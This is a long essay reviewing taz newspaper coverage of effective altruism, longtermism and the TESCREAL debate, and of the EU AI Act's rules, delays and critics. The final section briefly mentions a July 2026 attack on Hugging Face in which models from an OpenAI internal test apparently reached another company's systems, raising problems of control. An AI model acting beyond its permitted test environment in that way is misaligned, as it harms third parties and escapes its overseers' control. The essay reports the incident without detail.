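Leon Holly's "Anthropos, Ethos, Pathos" of 19 June covered Anthropic, a company with links to effective altruism. Holly found a wide gap between Anthropic's image as the conscience of the AI industry and its business. Two days later, Fabian Schroer's "Doing business with the end of the world" questioned whether the company's new chatbots were as dangerous as it said.

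Holly complains that Anthropic falls short of its ideals, while Torres considers the ideals themselves dangerous. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and warns that its stock market listing will bring the movement billions. This forecast has some support. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, and its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. It is unclear how much of this will go to effective altruist causes.

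Malte Engeler's essay of 21 June is the most radical of the taz texts. It opens with a line from Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine*, that some machines have to be destroyed so that they don't produce monsters. Merchant meant it to sum up both *Frankenstein* and the Luddites, organised workers who fought new looms in early 19th-century Britain. Engeler wants today's left to follow the Luddites' example and target AI in its physical and immaterial forms.

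The comparison causes Engeler a problem, because by his own account the Luddites protested against the capitalist use of the looms. If capitalist use is also the problem with AI, different owners and rules could fix it, and there would be a case for public alternatives to the companies' models. But Engeler says that AI itself is incompatible with an emancipated society and that its makers designed it that way. To support this, he would have to show that a model a university runs on its own computers, for instance to transcribe interviews, does the same damage as one a company uses to watch its staff. The makers' intentions can't settle this, because people often use technology against its makers' intentions, as pacifists did when they organised on a computer network the US military had paid for.

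### Who pays for a belief, and whether it is true

Most of these texts are about who holds a belief and whom it serves. Critics of longtermism have documented some of this in detail. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) traces money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2012, MacAskill had advised its founder, Bankman-Fried, to earn a lot of money to give away. FTX's charitable fund committed 14 million dollars to MacAskill's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and 15 million to another group he advises. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a New York jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

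These facts matter because a movement that depends on a few rich donors has a reason not to ask how they became rich, and donors can influence which questions researchers study. Gebru alleges such influence when she says effective altruism steers AI research, and grant records can confirm or refute much of her claim.

But grant records can't show whether future people matter morally, and a company's interest in a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. If Nosthoff uses "pure ideology" to mean ideas that serve the people who spread them, that label doesn't settle whether the ideas are true either.

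Crary does attack the content, arguing that effective altruists add up wellbeing from an imaginary standpoint outside society and so cannot see injustice, which people can understand only through its history. Some effective altruists reply that their method allows them to assess movements for social change and to use the methods of sociology. Crary thinks the standpoint itself rules this out. The effective altruists have the stronger argument, at least in principle, because funders in the movement have paid for political campaigns against battery cages, and such campaigns change the rules for a whole industry. But Crary has a point in practice, since a campaign with a countable result is easier to justify to such a funder than a tenants' movement.

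Singer also disagrees with the longtermists, although he inspired the movement they came from. He doubts that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. Even if it is, he argues, helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely to improve the future as anything else, and if it isn't, the help will still have been worthwhile. This challenges the fourth premise without relying on claims about anyone's motives. A longtermist would answer that reducing poverty and improving education do little to prevent a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

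The dispute is most concrete on climate change. Crary objects that MacAskill and Ord rank it below AI because it probably wouldn't kill everyone, and cites MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming. Brennan replies that Ord puts the chance of extinction through climate change at one in a thousand, and that anyone who counts future generations should find this more alarming than other people do. Both can be right, because longtermism may give climate change more weight than ordinary ethics does and still make it a lower priority, which determines what gets funded when money is short. Brennan adds that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, which reduces this effect.

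Brennan also argues that the ranking depends less on philosophy than on facts about AI. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to endanger humanity within 30 years. This is the strongest point in the essay, because it separates the warnings about AI from longtermism. If AI has a one percent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, that comes to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone yet to be born. A reader can reject longtermism and still want strict controls on AI. To refute the warning, a critic has to show that the one percent is far too high.

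### Is TESCREAL one ideology?

Brennan wrote this defence for *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, but concedes to Gebru and Torres that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that opponents in the AI debate share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delay costs lives. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the outsider to a medieval peasant who hears Republicans and Democrats quarrel and notices mainly that both believe in elections.

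Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman, or donate to buy malaria nets and don't think about space. heise online, which is otherwise receptive to the label, has a similar reservation about Thiel. It describes his statement that freedom and democracy are no longer compatible as his personal view, which does not necessarily represent the others.

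The history of the companies supports Gebru more than Brennan allows. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly out of fear of what AI might do in the wrong hands. Several of its researchers later left and founded Anthropic because they wanted to be more careful. Each time, worry about AI produced another competitor, which is good evidence that concern about safety has sped up the race. But this history gives little reason to think that the people involved want humans to die out, which Yudkowsky has spent years trying to prevent.

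There are also disagreements about what to do next, and these are hard to resolve. Farsight, a Danish magazine about the future, describes a split in Silicon Valley between effective altruists, who want to slow AI down, and "effective accelerationists", who want to speed it up. Musk has been on both sides. He called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, gave money to groups that study the dangers of AI and, in March 2023, signed a call for a pause in AI development. That same year he founded his own AI company.

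Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years but has since turned against its cause. In July 2026, taz published a report by Steffen Grimberg, headlined "A prize for the Antichrist", on an award for Thiel from the publisher Axel Springer. Thiel himself said in lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and mentioned Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples, according to the Washington Post.

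Engeler is much closer to Yudkowsky on whether to stop AI than either of them is to Thiel. Torres, as Brennan points out, also supports a moratorium on AI research, and would face the same difficulty as Yudkowsky in enforcing it against a country that refuses. Thiel is hard to fit into Sander's account, which attributes the extinction claim to "tech bros", because he thinks the people making that claim are the danger.

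## How does taz cover EU regulation of AI?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, *KI-Verordnung* in German, is milder than a moratorium. It lets companies build and sell most AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier ones. taz published the two news reports discussed below in the summers of 2025 and 2026, when new parts of the Act were about to take effect. Each time, the paper also reported on efforts to loosen or delay other parts.

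### The law and its timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) sets duties for AI systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, where an authority or company treats people worse because of unrelated behaviour. It classes other uses as high-risk, including sorting job applications, grading pupils and checking claims for social benefits. Companies that sell systems for these uses must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make sure a person can oversee them. Companies that offer chatbots mainly have to tell users they are dealing with AI. Most systems pose little or no risk, according to *AI Act*, a summary by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that also regulates electricity and telephone networks.

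Large models like those behind ChatGPT don't fit this scheme because they have no single use, so the Act has separate rules for them as "general-purpose" models. Their makers must document them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

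In 2026 the EU changed the Act before all of it had taken effect. On 7 May Glismann and Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that Parliament and the member states had agreed to weaken and considerably delay some duties for industry, and to ban AI tools for making sexualised deepfakes. The agreement led to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), which amends the Act. The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. The Ukrainian business newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda reported the new date of December 2027 under the headline "Something went wrong".

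| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | in force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | in force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-made content | August 2026 | in force |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and grading | August 2026 | postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as machines | August 2027 | postponed to August 2028 |

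The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Techzine's *The EU AI Act gets serious on August 2* explains that the Commission can now demand information about how companies train their models and what safety mechanisms they use.

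The Bundesnetzagentur handles most other supervision in Germany and also takes complaints. It received its powers on 29 July, when the German implementing law took effect (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The Bundestag had passed the law on 11 June (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, while the AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against (heise online, *Bundestag passes AI law*). Opposition motions to ban remote biometric identification in public places failed.

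Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the Viadrina university in Frankfurt (Oder), had said at a Science Media Center press briefing in early 2026 that the German draft might breach EU law. The Act, he said, assigns supervision of AI in sensitive areas such as policing to the data protection authorities, but the draft gave it to a new chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur.

### From the negotiations to the first duties

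The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, according to a timeline by Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024). Twelve days later, taz published a guest comment by the media ethicist Jessica Heesen, headlined "No panic about AI". She called the fear of a supposed superintelligence nonsense and said it was preventing debate about dangers such as the interests of Google or Amazon.

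The finished law is some evidence against her, because concern about extreme risks did not keep nearer ones out of it. Its rules for general-purpose models, which the negotiators added because of ChatGPT, cover copyright and training data as well as dangerous capabilities. Parliament approved the law in March 2024, and it entered into force that August.

The standfirst of a taz report from the summer of 2025 says that providers must make AI transparent from August and that industry wants to soften other rules. "Transparent" here refers to the duties of model makers, not to the visible labels for users, which came a year later. *KI-Verordnung nimmt Anbieter in die Pflicht* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, Datenschutz Hamburg, also describes these duties as new transparency rules for AI models.

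The standfirst stresses lobbying, and its verb, *aufweichen* ("soften"), suggests that loosening the law would make it worse. Supporters of the changes call them simplification. Still, taz was right to focus on this conflict, because the EU loosened and postponed other rules within a year.

Svenja Bergt's article of 7 August 2025 is about data deletion rather than the AI Act. According to the American digital rights group EFF, a US court in a copyright lawsuit had ordered OpenAI to keep all consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including those that users tried to delete. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, so OpenAI faced conflicting obligations. The article's standfirst describes an EU supervisory authority as reacting cautiously.

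Bergt's standfirst thus points to weak enforcement. A European authority could hardly overrule a US court, but it could have told users whether their right to deletion still applied. By October the court had ended the order, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats* (2025).

On 11 November 2025 taz ran three pieces on a Munich court's ruling that OpenAI had breached copyright in the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In a comment, Leclere argued that ChatGPT must pay fees for song lyrics, as websites do. The AI Act's duties for model makers had applied for three months by then, but they don't settle whether model makers must pay rights holders.

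### Labels in August 2026

*Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt, 2026), a news report of 31 July headlined "Watermarks for the AI image", explains the next set of rules. It opens with the changes users will notice. People and machines must be able to recognise AI-made content, and anyone who talks to a chatbot or an automated hotline must learn that it is AI. The opening lines also mention penalties for violations, but quote nobody. According to the standfirst, the report also explains why important rules were postponed.

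According to the photo caption, the Commission postponed the other rules by a year. The Commission proposed the delay, but Parliament and the member states, including Germany, approved it. For uses such as hiring and grading, the delay is sixteen months.

Some companies have already responded to the new rules. Anthropic said that future Claude models will watermark their text in a way that readers can't see but a detection tool can find, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). This might help readers like Junge, who doubted in June that she could tell human from machine writing. But the labels have gaps, as *Trügerische Transparenz* (2026), an article on netzpolitik.org, warned when the rules began.

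The Act requires publishers to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This gap would probably have covered Casdorff's AI-written opinion pieces in *Tagesspiegel*, which appeared before the rule took effect. Newspapers that want to tell readers more about their use of AI will have to set their own rules.

The EU was also working on digital laws other than the AI Act. On 21 October the member states agreed on a position that would let companies train AI on more personal data, as Rudl (2026) reported for netzpolitik.org in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Three weeks later Bergt (2026), in *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor*, wrote about a proposal for stricter consumer protection online, with new rules for video games, traders and influencers.

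### Public models and politicians' chatbots

On 21 April 2026, taz published "Power in the wrong hands", an essay by outside authors Jan-Philipp Siebold and Yannic Vitz. They fear that Europe's race to catch up in AI will repeat Silicon Valley's mistakes, and they call for an alternative to private actors. This proposal goes beyond the Act, which regulates what companies may do with their models but leaves the companies in control of them.

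Public alternatives exist on a small scale. In 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, an open language model. No university can spend as much on computing as the leading companies do, but a public body could build on an existing open model. Raoul Spada reported in July that open models were catching up, which makes cost a weaker objection to public alternatives.

Public ownership would still require regulation, because many of the high-risk uses in the Act are things that states do, such as policing, border control and deciding on benefits. People who distrust a company's control of AI may have as much reason to distrust an interior ministry's. A cooperative like the one that owns taz would be another option, though it would need far more money than a newspaper does.

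Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, is concerned with how governments use AI. In a guest comment for taz on 18 June, headlined "Bias and hallucinations", he dismisses the outrage over politicians who use AI and says it is more important to analyse the risks of replacing people with machines.

His organisation had already begun one. In April, *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh 2026) discussed the often nonsensical figures in the US tariffs of 2025, then subtler kinds of bias. *Orientierungshilfe Chatbots*, a guidance paper by Loi, Marsh and Helming (2026), warns politicians and officials that chatbots tend to flatter. A minister who asks a chatbot about a favourite plan may therefore get a well-written case for it and mistake this for advice.

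The column *Roboter-Republik* on netzpolitik.org gives a reason to take the outrage seriously, arguing that politicians who let machines speak for them lack authenticity, which is part of what makes politicians legitimate. That is a fair complaint about speeches, but Spielkamp's concern extends to the briefings that shape decisions. Few people ever see these, so the public can't object to them as it can to a speech.

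The Act helps little here because it classes systems for assessing asylum applications as high-risk, but not an ordinary chatbot that an official asks to compare two policies. Parliaments and ministries could close part of this gap themselves by requiring staff to record when a chatbot contributed to a decision.

### Too heavy or too weak?

The best critics of the Act's burdens don't reject regulation itself. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the technical university in Deggendorf, Bavaria, complained at the same Science Media Center briefing as Hacker that the Act does not make clear what an "AI system" is. He had worked on a legal commentary that takes twenty or thirty pages to explain the few lines defining the term, and said companies have no time to read such commentaries. He thinks this makes innovation more expensive and drives it elsewhere. He also asked what gap the Act was supposed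 to fill, since many industries already had their own safety rules.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only give companies more time to prepare for duties she considers excessive. The industry association Bitkom also found too many questions still open when the August rules took effect (*Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts*, 2026).

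Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who was involved in the Act's early stages, defended it at the briefing. She said the Act imposes strict rules only where the risk is high, and that its image as a monster that makes AI development in Europe impossible is false. But she agreed with Glauner about the definition, and thought the Commission's guidelines had made it worse.

Glauner's evidence for lost innovation is weak. When the moderator asked for an example, he described companies that give up on AI because they fear something might be illegal, and said he tells them to go ahead. Their fear shows that they misunderstand the law, not that obeying it is expensive. Nobody can measure the cost of obeying the high-risk rules until those rules apply.

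His point about the definition is stronger. A firm may have to pay a lawyer to find out that the Act doesn't cover it, and that expense hurts a small firm far more than Google or Microsoft. Axios reports that the American giants are complying, but this is little evidence of how hard the Act is on a company with twenty employees.

From the left, by contrast, the German edition of Jacobin (2024) criticised the Act for being full of exemptions and for letting developers assess the risks themselves. Industry calls the reform too slow, while digital rights groups say it goes too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

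Self-assessment saves companies money, but it protects people only if an authority can check the results and find the errors. Hacker and Glauner both want the authorities to have enough money. Glauner points out that IT experts in the German public service often get the same pay grade as grammar school teachers. A competent regulator would help both camps, because it could also give small firms the clear answers they lack.

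taz does report that industry wants looser rules, though its 2025 standfirst gives the demand without the reasons. A better argument for the critics can be found in a comment that isn't about the Act at all. In September 2025 Ralf Pauli argued in taz that new AI programs can do what schools seldom manage and support each pupil individually. The Act treats a program as high-risk if it evaluates pupils' results in order to steer their learning, so the rules could delay some of the products Pauli welcomes. They exist because such a program can also misjudge a child and keep setting work that is too easy.

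### The most capable models

Of the Act's provisions, the rules on systemic risk most closely match what alarmed taz's commentators in the summer of 2026. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control among the possible dangers, and the attack on Hugging Face involved both. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI announced the attack. Neither the standfirst of the 2025 report nor the opening of Bergt's 2026 report mentions the rules on systemic risk.

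Ulrike Winkelmann's complaint that the state regulates every egg boiler but treats AI differently is only half right. As Wendehorst explained, the Act largely treats AI like an ordinary product, using the usual methods of product safety law. The timetable supports Winkelmann's complaint, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Her question about who is liable falls mostly outside the Act, but the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software.

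Hellfritsch held OpenAI's developers responsible for the July attack, but it is unclear whether they are responsible under the Act. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This exemption may cover OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI could argue that it never intended to test in real-world conditions, and the Commission could reply that the models had reached another company's working systems.
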